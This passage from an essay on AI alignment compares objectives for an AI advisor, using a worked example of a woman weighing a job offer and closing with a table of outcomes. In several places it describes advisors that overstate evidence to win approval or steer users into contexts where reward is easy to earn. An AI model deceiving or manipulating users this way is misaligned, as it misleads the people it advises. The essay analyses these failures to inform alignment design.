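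The division of labour also assumes that Dana has settled values for the plans to serve. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that this holds in general and argue against making preferences the target. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, often on the spot. Preferences can be incomplete, because people cannot always compare one value with another. They also depend on other people and on circumstances, including oppressive ones, so satisfying them may not be good for the person. A single reward function is acceptable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

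Weighing career against home may not be such a task. If Dana has no settled balance between them, the value of going at a probability of 0.8 is a range from −0.8 to 6, and going is neither better nor worse than staying. An advisor that maximises expected reward would put a probability on each possible balance and recommend going. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the advisor describe the choice, admit that it can't rank the options, and help her decide.

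They also warn about assistants that add up rewards from different contexts. Such an assistant gains by moving people into contexts where reward is easy to earn. For example, it might steer Dana from asking whether to take the job to asking how to write the acceptance letter. They propose an assistant that ranks outcomes within a context but has no preference between contexts, although they say it remains unclear how to build one at scale.

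Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the norms of a role, which for a general advisor means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits its uncertainty about what a person wants, respects her autonomy, lets her values grow without manipulating them, and takes other people into account. They leave the exact norms for society to negotiate. These norms give the advisor a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on Dana's payoff in any one conversation. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants to meet human judgements of good assistance, and people who judge only the conversation can be misled in the same way as people who rate it. A reply of 0.95 may look like clear, supportive help to anyone who hasn't seen the evidence.

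### Widening what she can achieve

An advisor could also try to increase what Dana is able to do, whatever she turns out to want. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists recent work on this, including *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. This approach is attractive because the advisor may not need to know Dana's type, as the second title suggests.

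One common measure of empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's action can carry about what happens next:

max over Pr(a) of I(a; x′)

where I is mutual information. Dana can go or stay, and anyone who sees where she works next year can tell which she chose, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the advisor points out a third option, such as asking the firm for two days a week at home, and that arrangement is also recognisable afterwards, her empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This objective therefore rewards something that the others miss when the modeller fixes the list of actions in advance.

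However, the honest report does not raise Dana's empowerment. She can go or stay whether or not she knows that the firm is probably sound, so her empowerment is 1 bit either way. The measure also counts bad options as much as good ones, and maximising it may favour delaying any commitment that rules out other options. A designer can fix these problems by measuring how well each possible type of Dana could do given what she knows. If she fully trusts the advisor, the honest report then scores 3 and silence scores 0. But this calculation needs a reward function for each type and a probability for how the firm will fare, and the objective is then her expected reward again.

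### The objectives compared

The values below are averages over Dana's two types, with 0.8 as the true chance that the firm is sound. The advisor can send one figure or stay silent.

| What the advisor maximises | With full trust | With low trust (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Her reward, by the advisor's beliefs | reports 0.8 or another figure that works as well, 3 | overstates, 3 |
| Her reward, by her own beliefs, one message at a time | leaves her at home, 0 | leaves her at home, 0 |
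| Her reward, by her own beliefs, whole policies | reports 0.8, 3 | reports 0.8 or stays silent, 0 |
| Her approval at the end of the chat | overstates, 2.6 | overstates, 3 if it says 0.95 |
| Her approval after the outcome | as for her reward by the advisor's beliefs, 3 | overstates, 3 |
| Her reward, with a heavy penalty on influence | stays silent, 0 | stays silent, 0 |
| Her reward, with honesty as a constraint | reports 0.8, 3 | reports 0.8, 0 |
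| Accurate facts and plans for her own values | reports 0.8, 3 | reports 0.8, 0 |
| Her empowerment, in bits | is indifferent, 0 to 3 | is indifferent, 0 to 3 |
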